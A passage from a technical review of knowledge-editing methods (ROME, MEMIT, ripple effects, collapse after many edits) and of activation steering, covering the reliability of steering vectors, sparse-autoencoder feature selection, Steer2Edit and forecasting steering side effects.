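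Later work found a related pattern in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

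Such corrections also mean that the effects of removing layers separately may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a layer contributes 1 and the next layer cancels a fifth of whatever it receives, leaving 0.8. Removing only the first layer lowers the result by 0.8, and removing only the second raises it by 0.2. These effects add up to a fall of 0.6, but removing both layers lowers the result by 0.8. The error is much smaller than with A and B, and regression on random ablations might account for some of it. Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in the Phi models they examined. Shah and colleagues ran their language-model tests on GPT-2 and Phi-2, so the correlations they found may not hold for families such as Llama and Gemma.

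## Does a fact edit reach the facts that depend on it, and do many edits add up?

Suppose someone edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model now answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is, but it may still direct a visitor there through Paris. After several hundred edits to other facts, the model may lose the edit about the tower or stop producing coherent text.

ROME's formula sets what one layer returns for one subject. It doesn't determine how later layers will use the new value in a chain of reasoning, so an edit may not reach the facts that depend on it. The formula also limits the damage from a single edit at that layer, but not the total damage from several hundred edits.

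### Testing the implied facts

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that later studies use. It contains 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular subjects, all from the public database Wikidata, with about 19 to 27 test questions for each edit. The table illustrates four of the benchmark's six criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. It also gives GPT-2 XL's average accuracy over the whole benchmark.

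| What the question tests | Example | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A further step from the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| An indirect route to the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Facts that should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% | 39.1% |

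The last row shows that the edits destroyed most of the correct answers they should have left alone, since Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. This is unsurprising because the key in ROME's formula represents the subject and not the relation, so the edited layer returns nearly the same new value for any question about Prince.

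The formula is a poorer guide to the two-step questions. Accuracy on them was about the same as on questions that name the edited subject, though one would expect them to be harder. A question about "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain Prince's name, so his key may never arise at the edited layer. The comparison is rough, since the two sets of questions differ in other ways too.

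Accuracy averaged over all six criteria ranged from 38% to 66% across models and methods, and larger models did better. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures in each of three models. The model had kept its old answer in only 20.5–27% of them. In the rest, it produced a wrong or irrelevant answer, or a statement that the answer was unknown.

The models could draw many of these inferences when the new fact was in the prompt. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. This suggests that much of the problem lies in how the weight edit inserts the fact, not in the model's ability to reason from it.

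A subject's popularity is a rough sign that an edit may not reach related facts. In GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because popular subjects have more connected facts. But the model already answered 76% of the questions about popular subjects correctly and only 34% of those about random ones, so filtering questions on this basis left different kinds in the two groups. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also filters edits, and between 18 and 99 of 100 passed, depending on the model and method. Its scores are similarly hard to compare because they cover different sets of facts.

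### Predicting the spread from gradients

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a quantity that would show which facts an edit reaches. A simple argument suggests one. If an editor raised the probability of a fact x by taking a small step of size η along its gradient, the probability of another fact y would change by about

ΔP(y) ≈ η ∇P(x) · ∇P(y)

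Facts with similar gradients should therefore change together. Qin and colleagues measure the similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which they call GradSim:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(x), ∇P(y))

The measure is calculated from the model's original answers, for example that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States and that he speaks English. An editor can therefore compute it before changing his citizenship to Syrian, to see whether the model is likely to change his language to Arabic as well. The argument applies only loosely to real edits, because ROME and MEMIT don't take small gradient steps, and they make a new answer more likely instead of the original one.

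The correlation with actual spread was still strong. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edited with ROME and MEMIT, it reached as high as 0.85, depending on the measure of success, one of which was the rise in the log-probability of the implied answer. A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to 72% of the variance, but the points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are successful and unsuccessful edits. Two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either of them. Qin and colleagues didn't choose a cutoff and test it on new facts, and they describe the result as correlational. They found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same, so an editor couldn't have used GradSim to foresee the damage to the fact about Prince's mother.

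GradSim also failed on negation. After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The abstract attributes such failures to low GradSim, but the experiment found very high similarity between a fact and its negation. GradSim correctly predicted that the edit would spread to the negated sentence, but not that the result would be illogical.

A related error occurred when the edited models answered "Syria" to a question about DiCaprio's language. In this case the error was visible in the gradients, where the edited fact was much more similar to "Syria" than to the correct answer, "Arabic". An editor could compare several candidate answers in this way, but would have to think of the candidates first. GradSim did best at predicting transfer between languages. In Baichuan, a bilingual model, the similarity between the Chinese and English versions of a fact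 was close to zero, and edits made in one language mostly failed in the other.

Some researchers use "ripple effect" for damage to facts that have no logical connection with the edit. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) reports that even the best editing method it tested severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts, as measured in the model's internal representations. It proposes retraining the model on the facts most at risk.

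### Editing along a reasoning circuit

GradSim compares two facts but doesn't show how the model gets from one to the other, which Zhao and colleagues traced. To name the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen, a model has to get from Santos to Portugal, then to Marcelo de Sousa. In GPT-2 Large, they restored one component at a time on corrupted versions of 100 such questions. Some attention heads mainly recovered the intermediate answer (median layer 23) and others mainly the final answer (median layer 31), although the largest group recovered both. ROME and MEMIT edit earlier MLPs and leave these heads unchanged.

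Their editing method, MCircKE, published in April 2026, first looks for the circuit, meaning the components and connections that the model uses for the whole chain. It runs the model on the question about Santos and on the same question about Lionel Messi, whose answer is Javier Milei. If x is the activation passing along a connection, the score of that connection is

score = (x for Santos − x for Messi) × average gradient of the loss with respect to x

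The average covers five points between the two inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important connection. The method keeps the connections with the largest scores (4,000 in GPT-2 Large). It then uses gradient descent to train small additional matrices for the weights in that circuit, so it is not training-free.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on MQuAKE, a benchmark of 3,000 edits with questions that need two to four steps. The next table gives accuracy on these questions, with accuracy on the single facts in brackets. CaKE, a competing method, fine-tunes the model on generated multi-step questions.

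| Model | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0% (53.0%) | 35.0% (71.7%) | 50.4% (64.9%) |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5% (61.5%) | 40.5% (76.7%) | 49.0% (73.9%) |
| GPT-J | 23.2% (52.5%) | 56.3% (85.3%) | 59.3% (85.2%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% (85.8%) | 35.4% (84.5%) | 46.2% (87.9%) |

The circuit helped most in the smallest model. In GPT-J, MCircKE beat CaKE by only three points. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most recent model, ROME scored about seven points below MCircKE without training any weights. MCircKE lost some accuracy on single facts in the GPT-2 models and had little effect on two tests of general ability. It needs a new search for every fact, and Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time.

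They used the circuit to choose where to train and didn't try to predict which chains of reasoning would succeed. They found a suitable circuit size by experiment. With 100–300 connections, four-step accuracy in GPT-2 Large fell to about 25%, and going beyond 2,000 brought little further gain. The tracing also starts from a particular chain of facts, so an editor has to know beforehand which consequences matter.

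The evidence that the location matters is stronger here than for causal tracing. On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, training the traced circuit gave 67.7% on multi-step questions, compared with 39.3% for training the whole model, 26.0% for all the MLPs, and 15.1% for an equal number of random connections. The results don't include a comparison with one fixed circuit for all facts. Circuits for different facts overlapped far more than expected by chance, so a fixed one might do nearly as well. Zhao and colleagues suggest reusing circuits to save computation, which would also show how much tracing each fact individually contributes.

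### Collapse after many edits, or one

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made ROME edits one after another in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. At first, nearly every new edit succeeded, but the models gradually lost earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, a model suddenly lost almost all its earlier edits, failed the ordinary tasks and became hard to edit further. With MEMIT, this collapse came later, after about 1,400 edits in GPT-J.

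With ROME, the last edit before the collapse caused it. That edit ruined the model even when Gupta and colleagues applied it before any others, and such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. With MEMIT, the last edit was harmless when applied first, so its effect depended on the edits before it.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, then tried the edits in CounterFact one at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model. Out of 21,919 ROME edits to each model, 77 caused collapse in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. A single edit stating that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter made GPT-J produce nonsense. Earlier evaluations had probably missed such cases because they reported averages or tested only a sample.

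Yang and colleagues noticed that in the two GPT models, the edits that caused collapse usually had a single common word as their subject, at the start of the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,392 new edits that fitted this pattern, and 469 of them (34%) made GPT-2 XL collapse, compared with about 0.4% of the edits in CounterFact. This is one of the clearest successful predictions of which edits will fail, and they made it without knowing the mechanism.

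### Why those edits broke the model

The cause was the mismatch in ROME's published code between the key averaged over random prefixes and the key from the bare prompt. This did no harm to most facts, but *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* shows why it matters when the subject is the first word. The model then has no earlier text to attend to in the bare prompt, and in the GPT models the resulting key is very different from the averaged one. In these cases, the denominator of ROME's update averaged 0.04 in GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.60 for normal edits, so the update became enormous.

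Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral place a special token before every prompt, so the subject is never first, and these edits don't harm them. Without that token, Llama and Mistral models collapsed too, as expected if this explanation is right. The 21 collapses in Llama 2 are an unexplained exception. Their subjects end in a full stop, and the same edits do no damage in the other models.

Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapses, but many of those edits then failed. In GPT-2 XL only 5% succeeded, because the bare test prompt still produced the unusual key. Putting random text before the test prompt raised the success rate to 100%, though the edits worked on only 17% of paraphrases.

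An explanation after the fact can mislead. In January 2024, Gupta and colleagues called the disabling edits a "fundamental limitation" of ROME. By March, two of the same researchers had traced them, in *Rebuilding ROME*, to ROME's code. In the two years since ROME appeared, nobody had used the mechanism to predict the collapse, although anyone could have calculated the size of the update for each fact.

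Correcting the ROME code prevented the sudden collapse of GPT-J over 5,000 sequential edits, but not the gradual decline. At the end, 98% of the new answers were still more probable than the old ones. For similar subjects, however, the true answer was more probable than the inserted one only 60% of the time, compared with 81% when each edit was made to a fresh model.

### From thousands of edits to millions

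*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to two causes. One is that the search for the new value runs too long. Unedited models gave facts they recalled correctly a probability of 0.39–0.52, while many edits pushed the new answer above 0.9. The other is that the edited matrices grow. Over 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, their norm (overall size) grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. Larger weights give the edited layers more influence on the residual stream, which helps the new facts override everything else but also drowns out information needed for other tasks.

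After those 10,000 edits, MEMIT scored about 50% each on new facts, paraphrases and similar subjects. These scores measure which of two answers is more probable, so guessing would give 50%. Gupta and colleagues proposed ENCORE, which stops the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable and penalizes the size of the weight change. ENCORE still has a closed-form solution, and they report no loss on six general tasks after 10,000 edits in batches of 100.

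Other methods rely on normalization. For each edit, *UltraEdit* (2025) takes the input to the edited layer and the gradient at its output, and joins them into a vector z. If m and σ are the running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, it replaces z with

(z − m) / σ

before solving a ridge regression for the weight change. UltraEdit is training-free. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (2025) introduced RLEdit, which uses the same normalization but also needs a trained auxiliary network. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose different layers for different facts.

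| Method | Edits in sequence | Training-free? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, original code | 100–1,000 | yes | sudden collapse |
| MEMIT | about 1,400 | yes | sudden collapse |
| ROME, consistent keys | 5,000 | yes | gradual decline |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | yes | no loss on six general tasks |
| RLEdit | 15,000 | no | stable editing scores |
| HiEdit | 20,000 | no | early and recent edits still work in examples |
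| UltraEdit | 2 million | yes | stable editing scores |

The results for larger numbers of edits warrant some caution. *UltraEdit* acknowledges that it did not evaluate the edited models' performance after 2 million edits. *HiEdit* shows RLEdit failing on some of the same kinds of long sequence, but only in example outputs. Both the RLEdit and *HiEdit* runs used ZSRE, which phrases facts as questions. Gupta and colleagues found in 2024 that after successful edits in this format, models gave the wrong answer about 70% of the time when they had to complete a sentence stating the same fact. A model could therefore pass 20,000 such tests without being able to use most of the facts in ordinary text.

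Normalization was explained only after the methods that use it were developed. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that performance collapsed at once when they removed it. With normalization, later edits went better if the model had already received thousands of earlier ones, whereas they would go worse if edits used up the model's capacity. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each edit improves the running averages, which keeps the weight changes small and reduces interference between them. One assumption, that the gradients drift less and less as editing continues, can't be verified directly, though their running estimates behaved that way. The theory has a new implication, that a few practice edits beforehand should help, and they built this warm-up into their own method, StableEdit.

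### Warning signs

The size of the weight change is a useful warning for single edits. An editor can calculate it before installing the edit, and with ROME's original code, the edits that disabled the model stood out clearly by this measure. It is less useful for a long sequence of edits. During the MEMIT runs, the distance between the edited and original weights rose steadily and then jumped, but the jump coincided with the collapse. The steady rise shows that the risk is growing, but not how many more edits can be made before the model collapses.

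Perplexity can be measured only after an edit, but the edit can still be undone. It catches damage that the usual side-effect tests miss. In one example from Yang and colleagues, an edit to GPT-2 XL raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 while the model kept a perfect score on unrelated facts. Their threshold for collapse, a perplexity of 1,000, is too high to catch gradual damage. A series of 107 ordinary MEMIT edits raised Llama 2's perplexity only from 37 to 100 but cut its accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 18.6% to 1.2%.

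## How reliably does steering along a known direction work?

Steering is meant to shift a behaviour on every input, while editing a fact is meant to change answers about one subject. We can ask whether the behaviour shifts as intended before asking what else the steering vector changes.

### What the editor has to choose

Most of the reliability studies use Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which builds the vector from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which matches the behaviour. The researcher appends each answer in turn, records the residual stream at the answer token, and averages the difference between the two recordings over all the questions to get v. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the strength α, the token positions and the wording of the prompts.

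The layer is the easiest setting to choose. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried steering at every layer of two chat models on validation questions and found that the best layer hardly varied between behaviours. They chose layer 13 for Llama-2-7B and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14B. As with the golden layer for fact edits, one search per model seems to be enough.

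*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat built from seven types of prompt. Some vectors came from activations at an appended answer, and others from activations at the end of a prompt whose instructions or worked examples encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. No type of prompt was clearly better on average, yet vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost perpendicular. The fact that a vector works is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the behaviour along that direction.

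Steering strength (α) is harder to set, because extrapolating from weaker steering would have missed sharp drops in refusal in two models. Sun and colleagues steered LLaMA-2-70B-Chat to refuse harmful requests that contained jailbreaks (text designed to stop a model from refusing). The refusal rate rose from 66.6% without steering to 74.3% at α = 0.5, 78.9% at 1 and 79.4% at 1.5, then dropped to 57.7% at 2. By then, accuracy on ordinary tasks had fallen from 51.8% to 23.0%, so the model was probably too damaged to refuse coherently. In the diffusion model Dream, which receives the vector at every denoising step, the refusal rate fell from 79.5% at α = 0.20 to 42% at 0.22, although this comes from a single run.

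### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested CAA on 40 datasets, most of them sets of 1,000 questions about a model's personality, attitudes or willingness to behave dangerously. They scored each answer as the logit of the option matching the target behavior minus the logit of the other option. Steerability is the slope of a line fitted to this score at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

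For every behaviour, the slopes for individual questions varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, almost half the questions moved the wrong way. Averages can hide this. If two-thirds of the questions rise by 2 and the rest fall by 1, the average still rises by 1.

The format of the questions explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomized whether the matching answer was labelled A or B, so the vector should not have favoured either letter. The models were still easier to steer towards B in one dataset and towards A in another, and some datasets showed a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". No single correction would remove the bias, because the preferred option differed between datasets. In many datasets, most of the variation had no known cause.

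Braun and colleagues found similar results on 36 datasets, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. At α = 1, about a third of all questions moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and at 50% a given question is as likely to move the wrong way as the right way. These figures count any fall in the score, however small, and a small fall often leaves the chosen answer unchanged.

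Vectors also have to work under prompts other than those used to build them. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked well mostly still worked, but the effect was weaker on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people usually steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

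### Which behaviours can be steered?

The same datasets tended to be steerable in both models that Tan and colleagues tested, so steerability seems to depend more on the behaviour, or on the questions about it, than on the model. Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activation differences that are averaged to make the steering vector. Suppose two questions about one behaviour give the differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), and two questions about another give (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both pairs average to the steering vector (1, 0). The first two differences each have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that vector, and the other two only 0.32, so the vector describes the first behaviour much better.

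Behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The same was true of behaviours whose activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped less along v. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that adding one constant vector is too simple for behaviours that the model does not represent along one direction. That is plausible, but the differences would also be scattered if the dataset mixed several behaviours or measured one badly.

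The evidence now covers more models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of matching activations + variance of the others)

Each variance is summed over all dimensions. If v has length 2, the ratio is 4/2 = 2 when each variance is 1 and 4/16 = 0.25 when each variance is 8.

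Across combinations of dataset and layer, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability (58% of the variance). The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets, so the ratio may also help in choosing a layer for a given behaviour. Causal tracing gave almost no help in choosing a layer for individual facts.

Part of the correlation may arise because the ratio and steerability can both increase with the length of v. Steerability is the change per unit of α, and a longer v moves the activations further per unit unless it is rescaled first. However, the agreement measure doesn't depend on length, and its correlation with steerability was nearly as high, between 0.63 and 0.82 depending on the model.

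To find out what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations from a known direction and many interfering ones. The ratio correlated strongly with how well v recovered the known direction (rank correlation 0.91) and only weakly with the number of interfering directions (−0.33). This suggests that steering often fails because the average misses the right direction. Because the artificial data were built with one right direction, they can't show whether a language model has one for each behaviour.

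An editor can calculate the ratio before steering anything and use it to forecast the average effect on a behaviour, but not which questions steering will backfire on. Bhattarai and Alhanai used only CAA and multiple-choice questions, and they didn't measure the fluency of steered text. They also report correlations but didn't choose a cutoff and test it on new behaviours.

### Is an interpretable feature a better handle?

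A sparse autoencoder provides ready-made, labelled directions. If a feature responds clearly to one concept, turning it up should make the model write about that concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 autoencoders they had trained on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B.

They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. Their steering score was the harmonic mean of three ratings, each from 0 to 2, for how well the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. A 0 on any one of these made the whole score 0.

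Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298 between autoencoders' interpretability and steering scores. This means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders steered better about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and absent for those with 520 or more active features per token. Because these comparisons are between whole autoencoders, they don't show whether the clearest features within an autoencoder are the best ones to steer with.

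*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives a reason why a clear label can mislead. The label describes what activates the feature, but steering depends on what the feature makes the model write. To measure the two separately, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov multiplied each feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find the 20 tokens the feature should promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they turned the feature up sharply on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and measured how much more likely the list's top-ranked token became.

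In a random sample of features from Gemma-2, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in early layers mostly detected input, and those in late layers mostly affected output. One feature in layer 8 responded strongly to the word "primary" but had an output score near zero. Steering with it at moderate strengths had no clear effect on a sentence about a woman in the distance, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Steering with a layer-22 feature that had an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair, though the feature's input score was zero.

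Arad and colleagues then filtered by output score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The table gives average scores for steering Gemma-2-9B at two layers, on the same 0-to-2 scale.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
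| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA (a form of fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported twofold to threefold gain uses the originally reported scores as the baseline. Compared with the paper's own rerun, the filter raised the scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The comparison with other methods also favors the filter, because it drops the concepts whose features fail the test, while the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all of them. Still, the filter did identify features that would steer well, and random filters of the same size made no difference in a separate test.

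Wang and colleagues proposed a selection rule that doesn't need a list of tokens. They amplified each feature, measured the change in the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens, and preferred the features with the largest change in either direction. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over selection by output score, although their average scores for the three models rose by only 41%, 37% and 13%. They also tested groups of high-ranking features and kept the group that steered best for each autoencoder, so part of the selection was by trial.

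After this selection, Wang and colleagues found no relationship between interpretability and steering (rank correlation −0.069). However, they correlated interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final score. Autoencoders that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain, which could have lowered the correlation even if interpretability still mattered for steering.

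*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, the features whose activity correlated most strongly with a behaviour were not the best set for steering. The selection rules that worked better in the other studies involve running a small version of the intervention and measuring its effect, so they rely more on testing features than on deducing their effects from what they mean.

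Interpretability may be more useful when training builds it into the model. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a model whose units had to be clearly on or off, and reports that edits to units in its deep layers were 50 to 184 times more local than edits to ordinary neurons. Locality measures side effects, so this result doesn't show how strong the intended effect was. There was also still a gap between detecting and writing. Most of the units in the MLP layers responded to a clear pattern, but only about half wrote something that matched a recognizable category of words.

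### Steer2Edit: from a direction to individual components

Steer2Edit uses the steering vector to decide which attention heads and neurons to change, and by how much. Sun and colleagues first collect responses that show the behaviour and responses that don't. For safety, these are refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. For each attention or MLP block, they take the difference between its average outputs on the two sets as a vector v.

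Each head or neuron has an output matrix W and an average input μ, so Wμ is its average output. Its score is the cosine between that output and the steering vector:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

A positive score means that the component usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a negative score means that it usually pushes against it. The size of the edit is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − τ, 0) / s

where τ is a threshold and s controls the overall strength. With τ = 0.2 and s = 0.2, a head with a score of 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, one with −0.3 gets −0.5, and one with 0.15 stays unchanged. The weight change is then a matrix of rank one:

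ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ, with k̂ = Wᵀv̂ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one. For an input h, the output along v̂ becomes

v̂ᵀ(W + ΔW)h = (1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖) × v̂ᵀWh

The edit therefore scales the component's existing contribution along v̂. If λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖, the contribution becomes zero and the edit is the directional removal described earlier. Scaling can backfire because a head that usually promotes refusal may suppress it on some inputs, and strengthening the head also strengthens that suppression.

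Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods, including CAA, using two models for each of three tasks. At matched performance on ordinary tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest of these methods by an average of 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness, and shortened reasoning by 12.2% more. But in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 49.9% to 88.2% and lowered average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions from 35.5% to 28.0%.

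Steer2Edit's advantage was smaller over AUSteer, which steers selected activation units instead of whole blocks. One AUSteer setting gave 77.2% refusals with 30.2% accuracy, and another gave 87.5% refusals with 16.0% accuracy. Part of Steer2Edit's advantage may therefore come from selecting components, but the two methods select different components, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that selection from the effect of the kind of edit.

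### Do the component scores matter?

Sun and colleagues tested five variants of the method. The next table shows the results averaged over all six models. Higher numbers are better in every column.

| Variant | Target behaviour | Ordinary tasks | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.786 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| Score not corrected for the size of the output | 0.413 | 0.094 | 0.039 |
| No threshold, so nearly every component changes | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.076 |
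| Same number of top components, chosen by a hard cutoff | 0.606 | 0.447 | 0.271 |
| k̂ replaced by the average input | 0.761 | 0.406 | 0.309 |
| k̂ replaced by the main input direction of W | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.349 |

The worst variant used the raw product of v̂ and Wμ instead of the cosine. Layers with large outputs then received very large edits, which broke the models. This shows that the scores need a common scale, but not that they identify the right components. A direct test of that would apply the same edit sizes to randomly chosen heads and neurons, and none of the five variants does this. The scores also cover only what a component writes directly, so they don't account for self-repair in later layers.

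The averages don't show how much the models differed. Removing the threshold reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on ordinary tasks to zero. In Gemma-2-2B, it slightly improved both truthfulness (from 57.0% to 58.0%) and accuracy on ordinary tasks (from 44.4% to 45.1%). The researchers couldn't tell from the scores beforehand which model would need the threshold.

Steer2Edit has separate strength settings for attention heads and MLP neurons, plus one for sparsity. Sun and colleagues chose these settings by search. They started with a grid of 125 combinations, discarded any that produced nonsense on 20 short prompts, then searched a finer grid for each model and task and kept the settings that did best on validation data. They also found that safety and truthfulness depended mostly on attention heads, while the length of reasoning depended mostly on MLP neurons. Knowledge of the components gave them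 better edits to search through, but they did not use it to predict how often an edited model would refuse or how much accuracy it would lose.

One later experiment skipped the search. The truthfulness vector depended on labels from QwQ-32B, a language model used to judge which responses were truthful. Sun and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel the responses, rebuilt the vectors and edited Llama-3-8B with the old settings. The two sets of labels matched for 84% of the responses. Truthfulness rose from 40.3% to 50.6%, compared with 53.1% under the original labels, and accuracy on ordinary tasks was higher than before (66.3% instead of 62.7%). The settings therefore carried over to a closely related vector in the same model, but nobody had predicted the change in the balance between truthfulness and accuracy.

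## Can the side effects of steering be forecast?

A steering vector can have its intended effect and still change other behaviours. Ong and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which steering a model to be concise made it seem less expert, and steering it towards harmless compliance or a particular style weakened its refusals. Developers usually find such effects only by steering the model and testing the few behaviours they thought to check. A forecast could show them beforehand which other behaviours to test.

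### Measuring side effects

Ong and colleagues first measured the side effects directly so that they could compare forecasts with them. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B along difference-of-means directions for behaviours such as empathy, initiative and detecting harmful intent. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the 67 directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and the researchers measured side effects only for those.

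They applied each direction at five strengths to 96 prompts and collected four responses to each prompt at each strength, about 128,000 responses per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every response on all 67 behaviours, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. The side effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the slope of j's rating against the steering strength, multiplied by the width of the range of strengths in which the text stayed coherent.

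Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median reliable effect was 0.20–0.25 points. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. About 64% of the variance followed a single pattern, in which the model either added examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions or became terser.

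The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was affected than on which was steered. The affected behaviour alone explained 34–49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5–15%.

Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control supports the measurements, but it covered six cases with one random seed, and none of the prompts tested resistance to jailbreaks, so it is weak evidence that a random direction leaves safety behaviour intact.

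The ratings also have limits. A second language model's ratings largely agreed with the first's (rank correlation 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, the researcher's and model's ratings met the team's target for agreement on only four behaviours.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Before steering a model, people often calculate the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the direction for a behaviour they want to protect, such as refusal. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction didn't predict its measured effect on refusal. The correlation was slightly negative in all three models (−0.22, −0.13 and −0.11), and none of these values was reliably different from zero.

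A more basic problem is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects of opposite sign, and for these any symmetric measure must get the sign wrong in one direction. Across all pairs, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in held-out side effects, and the best of several corrected versions explained 23%.

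### The first-order estimate

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, starts from the effect of a small push on a later feature. Let φⱼ(h) be the activation of feature j in a later layer when the residual stream at the steered layer is h. Adding α times the direction d gives

φⱼ(h + αd) = φⱼ(h) + α∇φⱼ(h)ᵀd + terms in α² and higher powers

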